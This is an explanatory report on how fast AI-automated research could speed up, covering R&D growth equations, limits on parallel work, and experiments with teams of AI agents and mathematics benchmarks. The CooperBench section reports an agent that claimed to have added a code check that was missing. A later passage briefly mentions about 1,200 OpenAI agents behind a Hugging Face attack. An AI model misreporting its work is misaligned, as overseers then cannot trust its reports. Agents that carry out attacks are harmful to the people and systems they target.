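A laboratory would gain little from extra researchers who repeated one another's work or had to wait for one another's results, even if it had plenty of data, compute for experiments and capacity to check findings. The rival views differ mainly on how much each additional researcher adds. Aschenbrenner expects a vast AI workforce to speed up research greatly, while people who stress judgement or organisation expect much of the extra labour to be wasted.

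### The standard law of research

Economists often describe the pace of research with an equation that Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software. E is the amount of research under way, for example the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

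The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, technology's percentage growth rate halves each time its level doubles. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this effect in 2020. Chan and colleagues summarise the finding that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress.

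The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery, or one may need a result that the other has not finished. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". The table shows how much research speeds up as more researchers are added, if nothing else changes.

| Researchers compared with today | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
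|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2 times as fast | 3 times | 5 times |
| 1,000 times | 8 times | 32 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 63 times | 1,000 times | About 16,000 times |

Chan and colleagues' central estimate is 20 million AI researchers, 5,000 times the staff of a laboratory that employs 4,000. By this formula, that workforce would make research 13 times as fast if λ is 0.3 and almost 390 times as fast if λ is 0.7. Forecasters mostly assume a value for λ. For instance, the AI Futures Model's square-root adjustment for coding labour amounts to a λ of about 0.5.

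### When self-improvement accelerates

Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. When r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas, and the growth rate stays steady.

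We can estimate r from past data without knowing λ or β. If technology and the number of researchers both grew at steady rates, research must have become harder just fast enough to cancel out the speedup from adding researchers. Then r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if software efficiency doubled every 6 months and the number of researchers doubled every 9 months, r would be 1.5.

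Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the standard case for acceleration. It estimates that the efficiency of large language models doubles about every six months, and concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, r is above 1, and full automation would start an accelerating loop unless something outside the equation stopped it.

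### Estimates of the returns to research effort

The estimates differ a great deal between fields:

| Field | Measure of research input | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | Research spending | About 0.32 (Bloom and colleagues) or 0.25 (Epoch AI's repeat of their analysis) |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Number of tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software | Number of authors publishing relevant papers | Medians above 1 |

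Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves the program's play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. The estimate also measures the returns to experiments more than to people, because its research input is the number of tests. For each of the other software fields, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate, which is too little data to check whether the equation fits. None of those estimates is clearly above 1.

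Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues used these results to work out how fast progress might accelerate. Averaged across the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 1.5 years.

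The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, and that 1,000 times as many make it about 16,000 times as fast, with no net loss from duplicated work or waiting. The data give little support to the separate values of λ and β, because only their ratio can be estimated from steady growth. Halving both leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration then takes more than two and a half years instead of one and a half. An r above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate, but r alone is not enough to work out how soon the acceleration would matter.

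### What could make r too high or too low

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. But neighbouring fields also contribute ideas, and AI companies use academic work. If the number of uncounted researchers increased faster than the number counted, research input grew faster than measured, and the true r is lower than estimated. If it increased more slowly, the true r is higher.

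The measures of progress are also imperfect. Existing estimates for AI mostly use training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much computing power a finished model needs to run. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the returns are similar for training efficiency and running efficiency. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training, such as better tools for agents, which could raise r.

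Growing computing power may have caused some of the progress that these studies credit to researchers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such changes might account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. A laboratory with fixed computing power could not count on more gains of this kind. The same article says that some earlier studies underestimated how fast software had improved, which would have made their estimates of r too low.

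A shortage of experiment compute could change the result completely. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in producing research and labour one-third, multiplying only the researchers has the effect of dividing λ by three, which lowers an r of 1.5 to 0.5. Using figures for AI laboratories, Ho and Whitfill found that this adjustment brings the returns below 1. The size of the adjustment depends on how well labour can replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish.

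### A ceiling on useful research

Under the standard law, research can go at any speed if there are enough researchers. With λ at 0.5, a team that needs a month to improve a factory could do it in ten minutes with about 19 million times as many people. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the example of a robot factory to argue that this is implausible. Engineers have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds of this work before the factory becomes more productive. They cannot do all the rounds at once, however many engineers join the team.

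Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that producing ideas differs from producing goods because a second identical factory doubles output, while making the same discovery again adds almost nothing. Adding researchers therefore speeds up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

He therefore adds a parallelization ceiling, which is the most research input that present tools and methods of coordination can use productively at once. Extra researchers help as before until research input reaches the ceiling, and any beyond that add nothing until the ceiling rises.

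Technology can raise the ceiling. A sufficiently accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes in parallel, and Trammell gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example from AI. But raising the ceiling is itself a research problem and runs into the same limits. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

1. If it rises at least as fast as research input, the standard result holds.
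2. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
3. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may lead to a higher growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

A simplified model, which is not Trammell's own, shows how demanding these conditions are. If the ceiling is already the limit and grows in proportion to A^φ, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λφ − β). That rate rises only if λφ is larger than β, which means φ must exceed 1/r.

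| r | φ must exceed | Rise in the ceiling needed while software becomes 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | More than 46 times |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | More than 22 times |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | More than 11 times |

If φ is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps up with the number of AI researchers. If φ is between 1/r and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. Progress grows at a steady rate if φ equals 1/r and slows if φ is below 1/r.

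The delay in the middle case can be large. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5. With the same first doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about two years if the ceiling keeps up, but only after about five years if φ is 0.8.

Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If he is right, historical estimates of r contain little information about how high the ceiling is or how fast it can rise. He still considers a technological explosion likely once research is automated, but he thinks the usual evidence is not enough to show that one will happen, and especially not when.

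Once there are as many researchers as can usefully work in parallel, another million AI copies add nothing. Better coordination tools raise that limit, and better research taste can make the researchers within it more productive. Trammell notes that AI may gain research taste much faster than people can. He adds that AI models presumably won't leave to found rival companies, which could greatly help progress according to some growth models.

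### Experiments that have to happen in sequence

Even with many more chips, a laboratory could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. So researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next.

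Training runs also contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that shortening each experiment takes technological advances, such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats this dependence on earlier steps as a property of certain problems, with examples from physics and sequential decision-making. It cites Amdahl's law for the limit that sequential steps place on the speedup from parallel work.

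Ord applies a similar idea to the whole loop in which AI improves AI. He defines the generation time as the time one trip around the loop takes. When r is above 1, the standard law implies that technology becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord proves that this kind of growth is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If training makes each generation take three months, the improvements can keep getting larger, but they can come only four times a year.

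Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects anything to become infinite, so this does not refute forecasts of very rapid progress. It does suggest that growth could be faster than exponential for a while, but only until the laboratory could no longer shorten the loop.

### Copies that think alike

A million copies of one model may be less useful than a million different researchers. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, they would all have the same biases. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. A commenter on LessWrong similarly suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times each.

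The statistics of averaging show how similarity can create a ceiling. If n judges score a research proposal and their errors have a correlation of c, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 10. With a million copies it is still about 10. The example is invented and covers only judgements, since copies that carry out different tasks do not lose value in this way. But choosing what to work on is a judgement, and that is where shared blind spots would do most damage.

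Trammell expects the problem to shrink. Neural networks are far easier to change than human brains, so further training and continual learning could eventually make a group of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size.

### Whether copies are easier to coordinate

Like Aschenbrenner, Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new instances don't need years of education and can exchange code and experiment records. He expects replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling by a large amount all at once.

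How much it helps to raise the ceiling on useful workforce size depends on how quickly the workforce grows. If the ceiling were 1,000 times the size of the human staff, a workforce that started at the human level would reach it after ten doublings. But full automation may increase the workforce suddenly. An AI workforce of 20 million would be 5,000 times as large as a staff of 4,000, so it would exceed that ceiling on its first day. The laboratory might still advance much faster than before, but adding more copies would no longer help.

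One LessWrong writer who broadly accepts Trammell's argument thinks AI will eventually overcome the coordination limit it describes. Agents that remember what they learn and share their internal states directly could plan together almost instantly. The main constraint would then be experiments that must happen in sequence. The writer also notes that the ceiling applies to technological progress, so robots that build more robots could still make the economy grow explosively by adding labour and machines, even if research were slow to accelerate.

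### Three imaginary companies

Another way to estimate the gain from more researchers is to ask how much a laboratory would lose with fewer. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a May 2025 essay by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies that each have the same total computing power, equal to 10 million years' use of an H100, a common AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
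|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading AI company | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. NormalCorp represents today's situation and has a year to work, while SlowCorp differs from it in the opposite direction and has only a week. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If so, he argues, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up research by at least a factor of 10. His best guess is about 20.

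The argument depends on the two steps being about the same size. Both change thinking speed by a factor of 50, but the number of researchers changes by a factor of 5 in one and 50 in the other. Greenblatt and Lifland make up for this by assuming that λ is about 0.7 below 4,000 employees and 0.3 above. Going from 800 to 4,000 researchers then counts as a factor of 5^0.7, or 3.1, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 counts as 50^0.3, or 3.2.

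Speed therefore matters far more than the number of researchers in this comparison. Speed and numbers together give AutomatedCorp about 160 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp, even without counting its better staff, so a guess of 20 already assumes that the fixed supply of compute cancels most of the gain. The computers that run 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed could instead run roughly 10 million at human speed. With λ at 0.3, those 10 million would provide only about 10 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp's staff. A laboratory can avoid much of the parallelization penalty by running fewer, faster copies, though this does not shorten the experiments.

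The steps differ more in the quality of the researchers. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people at about the level of NormalCorp's best. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of the progress, losing them hurts more than adding thousands of others like them helps. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this, but kept everyone within the range of human ability so that readers could picture the companies. They also assume that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of copies thinking alike.

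Greenblatt and Lifland consider the objection that today's companies have already balanced labour against compute, so losing researchers would slow them much more than adding researchers would speed them up. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that compute for AI research has grown by a factor of more than 10 million since 2012 without progress stalling, so today's ratio of labour to compute is probably not special. Imaginary aliens who worked like SlowCorp could also argue that working like us would hardly help them, and they would presumably be wrong.

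This reply makes it unlikely that returns run out exactly at today's level. But AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, and if returns run out anywhere within that range, the two steps would be unequal. They could also be unequal if experiments that must happen in sequence already take up much of the year.

Another objection, raised in the discussion on LessWrong, undermines the starting intuition. SlowCorp would struggle largely because today's methods do not suit a company that has 625,000 chips for each researcher and cannot complete an ordinary training run in a week. A company that had always faced those limits would have developed shorter, more parallel training runs and more automatic experiments. That company is the fair comparison, and it is hard to have any intuition about how well it would do.

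The commenter who pictured 1,000 groups finding the same 20 insights thought a factor of 10 more likely than 20, because large projects are hard to manage and integrate. The reply was that even with a severe λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would help about as much as making the staff 5 times as fast, and that the AIs are also 50 times as fast and more capable. Another participant suggested modelling research as a tree of discoveries. Extra workers help little if the tree is deep and narrow, because each discovery has to wait for the one before it, but many can work at once if the tree is wide.

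### Measuring the ceiling with groups of agents

Trammell proposes an experiment that would replace some of these guesses. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. They would then compare how much progress each group made. Because every group would start from the same point, the comparison could help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

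If ten times as many agents always made progress twice as fast, λ would be about 0.3. If adding agents beyond 100 no longer sped up progress, that would suggest a ceiling. The researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether the ceiling moved. They would also have to decide how much experiment compute to give each group, because if the total stayed the same as the groups got larger, a shortage of compute could look like a failure of coordination.

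In the longer paper behind the article, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), Trammell suggests a second test that uses the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have discovered them at the same time, but if some are valuable only in combination with others, researchers probably had to find them in sequence. Both tests concern a problem with a clear score and fairly cheap experiments, so the ceiling for open-ended research could well be lower.

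## Whether teams of AI agents outperform a single agent

Researchers have already run smaller tests of the kind Trammell proposes, with teams of two to a few dozen agents. Some teams did far better than a single agent, and others did far worse.

### One agent or several on the same budget

The broadest comparison comes from Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tools and instructions stayed the same throughout, and a single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. Its rivals were four kinds of team:

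- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A centralised team has a coordinating agent that divides the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also message one another directly.

The table shows how much higher or lower the best and worst teams' success rates were than the single agent's, averaged over the models. The differences are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

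| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
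| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent took these subjects one after another and covered too few of them.

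In Minecraft, a game in which players craft objects from materials, the order of the steps in a plan matters. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and then crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. The first two jobs needed almost no work, since the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory, but the team used much of its budget on messages about them.

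Teams also lose information because their members have to compress their findings for one another, whereas a single agent can see everything it has read and tried. Teams take more turns as well, with a centralised team averaging 27.7 per task and a hybrid team 44.3, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If each had 4,800 tokens for reasoning, the single agent could use about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left to reason well.

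A laboratory that gave every agent a full budget would avoid this problem but spend more on each result. The budgets in the comparison may also have been unequal. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but used roughly three times as many tokens per success, which is hard to reconcile with equal totals. The limit may have covered the agents' reasoning but not their messages to each other.

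### Unchecked errors and the 45% threshold

Independent agents had nobody to catch their mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2 times in these teams, compared with 4.4 times in centralised ones. They derived these figures from the agents' logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

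Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A strong agent leaves few failures for others to fix, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. If this holds generally, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, though laboratories will presumably also give those models harder tasks.

The 45% threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 results for software repair and command-line tasks. Office tasks were an exception, as decentralised teams outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The threshold is based on an estimate that extra agents help less where one agent does well. That estimate is no longer statistically secure once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks, so the threshold is a rough guide at best.

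Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting success explains only about 37% of the variation in results they had held back (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). It was better at choosing between structures, picking the best one in 87% of held-back cases. The tasks were also very short for research. The token budget was about a hundredth of what Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher's working day, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence that a task's structure affects whether a team helps, but it provides little evidence about projects that last for weeks.

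The ability of individual agents still seems to matter inside a team. In web research, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator in all three model families.

### A team that chooses its own directions

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, built a team specifically for long computational research. It normally has nine agents, of which three analysts propose experiments and six others run them. They begin with a task but no teams and no plan, and organise themselves as follows:

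1. Every agent posts possible directions on a shared forum and criticises the others' suggestions.
2. Once most agents have voted to end the discussion, one analyst writes a list of teams, each with its own direction. Alphabetical order determines which analyst does this, so no agent is permanently in charge.
3. Each team works through a queue of experiments. All results go into a shared record, which includes the best version so far and a list of dead ends.
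4. If a team goes about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or close teams.

Gao and colleagues compared this system with Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a single agent proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if the score improves. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had equal computing power for experiments, but the team used more tokens (less than ten times as many). The comparison therefore tests whether more thinking gets better results when computing power for experiments is fixed, as it is in a laboratory that is short of it.

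| Task | Measure | Team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks | Average leaderboard percentile | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Predicting how mutations change the binding of the coronavirus spike protein | Rank correlation | 0.838 | 0.809 |
| Improving the training of a small language model, 50 experiments | Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9790 |
| Continuing from the team's best version, about 100 experiments | Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.9730 | No improvement on 0.9777 |

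The protein result is the most convincing. Each system had three runs from the same starting program, and the gap between the team and the single agent is several times larger than the variation between runs. All three team runs found a useful way of transforming the data before fitting the model, and none of the single-agent runs did. The biomedical average is less certain because its standard error is six or seven points for each system and most tasks had only one run.

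With the language model, the team was faster but did not clearly reach a lower error. It reached an error of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. By its 83rd experiment, the single agent had reached 0.9773, about the same as the team's 0.9777 after 71. Two more team runs ended at 0.9780 and 0.9795.

The continuation is more favourable to the team. Both systems started from the best version the team had found in its first 50 experiments. The team accepted seven more changes, one of which was only a new measurement of the starting version, and the single agent accepted none. The team's first improvement changed the order of two operations inside the model. The single agent never proposed this in 100 attempts and kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. A wider range of ideas seems to have helped more than extra effort on the same ones,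 though each system was run only once.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In a task about communication between cells, agents that could not see one another's results scored 0.435, compared with 0.924 for the full team. Sharing results made no visible difference in a task about whether drugs block an ion channel in the heart, where isolated agents scored 0.853, the same as the average of three runs by the full team.

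Letting agents reorganise their teams during the run may also help. The language model's error was 0.9833 with teams that the researchers had fixed in advance, 0.9806 when the agents chose the teams at the start but could not change them, and 0.9794 when they began with the same teams as the full system's successful run. The full system, which could reorganise during the run, had the best result at 0.9777, but its three runs averaged 0.9784, so its improvement over 0.9794 could be partly luck.

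### How many agents a research task can use

Comparing the same system with different numbers of agents gives some idea of how large a team can grow. Higher is better for the first two measures below, and lower is better for the third.

| Task | Single agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-channel task | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Spike-protein task, starting from nothing | 0.593 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
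| Language-model training | 0.9790 | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

Fourteen agents were not the best choice on any of the three tasks, and on the protein task they did worse than one. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the difference between 9 and 14 agents on the heart-channel task is within the variation between repeated runs. The decline on the protein task is much larger than that. No single number of agents was best on all three tasks, and two agents matched or beat nine on two of them.

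Using four chips instead of one cut the average time per experiment from 9.7 minutes to 4.4, a speedup of only 2.2 times. Each training run took just a few minutes, so the agents' own reasoning and file handling took up much of the time. When experiments are this short, faster thinking would speed up research more than additional chips would.

A robotics experiment matches Trammell's proposal more closely, because the goal stays fixed while the number of agents changes. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each coding agent its own two-armed robot. The agents wrote and tested control programs, and copied successful methods from one another without human help. Eight agents mastered pushing a T-shaped block into place in about two hours, compared with about five hours for one agent. They mastered inserting pins into narrow holes in about 40 minutes, compared with more than an hour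 and a half for one agent.

Research therefore went about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast with eight times as many agents. If speed grows as the number of agents raised to the power λ, the parallelization penalty, then λ is about 0.4, in the middle of the range forecasters assume. But the number of robots also grew eightfold. Eight agents sharing one robot would presumably have gained less, so 0.4 is probably too high for a laboratory that adds researchers without adding equipment.

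The larger fleet also needed disproportionately more tokens to succeed. Its agents spent more of their time summarising one another's work, and each robot was idle for longer. Xiao and colleagues present this as using more tokens to save time, which a laboratory in a hurry might accept.

How a team divides its work matters as well as its size. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with two teams on a similar language-model task. In one team, three workers tested separate ideas and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones. In the other, three specialists took turns editing the same program, six turns in all, before anyone tested it.

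In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the single agent improved quickly and then stalled. The separate workers made faster early progress, while the specialists' shared program was more likely to crash. Shen and colleagues think the specialists' discussions suit deeper redesigns when there is more time. They gave each training run a fixed five or ten minutes, but the separate workers could train up to four versions in a round while the others normally trained one. Some of the workers' lead over the single agent may come from the extra experiments.

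### Combining work that overlaps

Separate experiments are easy to combine, because the team can keep the best result and discard the others. Building one program together is harder. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 652 programming tasks that each require adding two features to the same software. The features are compatible but usually affect the same parts of the code. Either one agent built both features, or two agents built one each, working on separate copies of the code and exchanging messages.

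Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on communication, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use.

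Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find the causes:

- In 42%, an agent carried on as if its partner had never described its plans.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check to the code and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because a direct question got no answer.

Starting with a plan might prevent some conflicts between agents' edits. Their edits conflicted 29% of the time when the first message contained a plan, compared with 52% when it did not.

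On 46 easier tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would happen even with perfect coordination, if each new agent added another feature that had to work. If each feature worked as reliably as it did with two agents, three features would all work about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The actual success rates were well below these, so coordination probably got worse as the groups grew.

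The test is deliberately hard on teams because the features overlap and neither agent can look at its partner's code to check for a promised change. A laboratory could let agents see one another's work and test the combined program after every change. The agents in *AutoScientists* worked similarly, building on recorded results and a tested program instead of promises. Newer models may also coordinate better than the 2025 models in this test.

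In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Eight people form 28 pairs, and 32 people form 496. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the same effect by having 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the number of agents grew to about eight, then rose.

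This does not make eight the best team size, because the experiment did not measure how good the applications were or how soon they were ready. Total token use also rose with every increase in the number of agents, so a single agent always used the fewest tokens. Wu and colleagues also designed a team in which most communication goes through a coordinator. It produced work of competitive quality with about as many tokens as other team designs, but took longer. A coordinator reduces the number of conversations, but work may have to wait until the coordinator can handle it.

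### Large projects that come with their own tests

Agents can still complete very large engineering projects together. In July 2026, one engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows that rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in the programming language Rust. The workflows converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

Bun already had a test suite, a large collection of automatic checks on what the program should do. Agents could convert one part, run the tests and correct their mistakes without waiting for the engineer to read every line. They could also divide the work by following the structure of the original program, since earlier developers had split it into parts and decided how those parts fit together. Without the tests, the engineer would have had to read a vast amount of new code to judge it, or trust the agents' own reports.

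The port was not a controlled comparison, so it does not show how much faster 50 workflows were than one. Tests can also miss faults that nobody thought to check for. But the port does suggest that agents can avoid the failures in *CooperBench* when they have a detailed specification and a quick way to check their work. Large groups of agents can also organise themselves without instructions, as the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack did.

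### Dividing research and trusting its results

A research project includes tasks like those at both extremes of Kim and colleagues' results. Searching the literature or testing rival explanations can be split up much like financial analysis. Following up a surprising result is closer to planning in Minecraft, because each experiment determines which to run next. A laboratory could use many agents for the first kind of work and a single strong agent for the second, but somebody would have to recognise which kind each task was.

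The research teams in these experiments could also use a score to see within minutes or hours whether an idea had worked. Even the robots depended on automatic checks that agents had built with human guidance. A laboratory exploring a new question may have no such score. In that case, a group's shared record is only as reliable as the judgement of the agents who write it.

False failures are a particular danger because they can discourage every other agent from trying a good idea. *AutoScientists* repeats an experiment when the improvement is small enough to be chance, but it discards an experiment that shows no improvement after one run. A programming mistake can therefore put a good idea on the list of dead ends.

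## How well AI systems reason at research level

Research-level reasoning includes interpreting results well enough to keep good ideas off a list of dead ends. AI models are much better at some parts of this reasoning than at others. They now solve many hard problems that people set for them, especially in mathematics. They seem weaker at choosing what to work on and at reaching conclusions that an expert accepts, although there is much less evidence about those abilities.

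### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% or 6%. A Manifold forecasting question from that day, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, gives 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98%.

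Epoch AI had corrected the problem set before Astra took the test. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the official answer is wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the last jump. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. The access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had kept private, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

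Tests of this kind leave out some of the difficulty of research because somebody has already solved each problem. A researcher working on an open problem doesn't know whether a solution exists or whether known methods can reach it.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. About 650 of the many hundreds he posed remained unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered both difficult and important. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he picked only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

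The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

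These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated.

Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and different agent setups. It solved five problems at least once:

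| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

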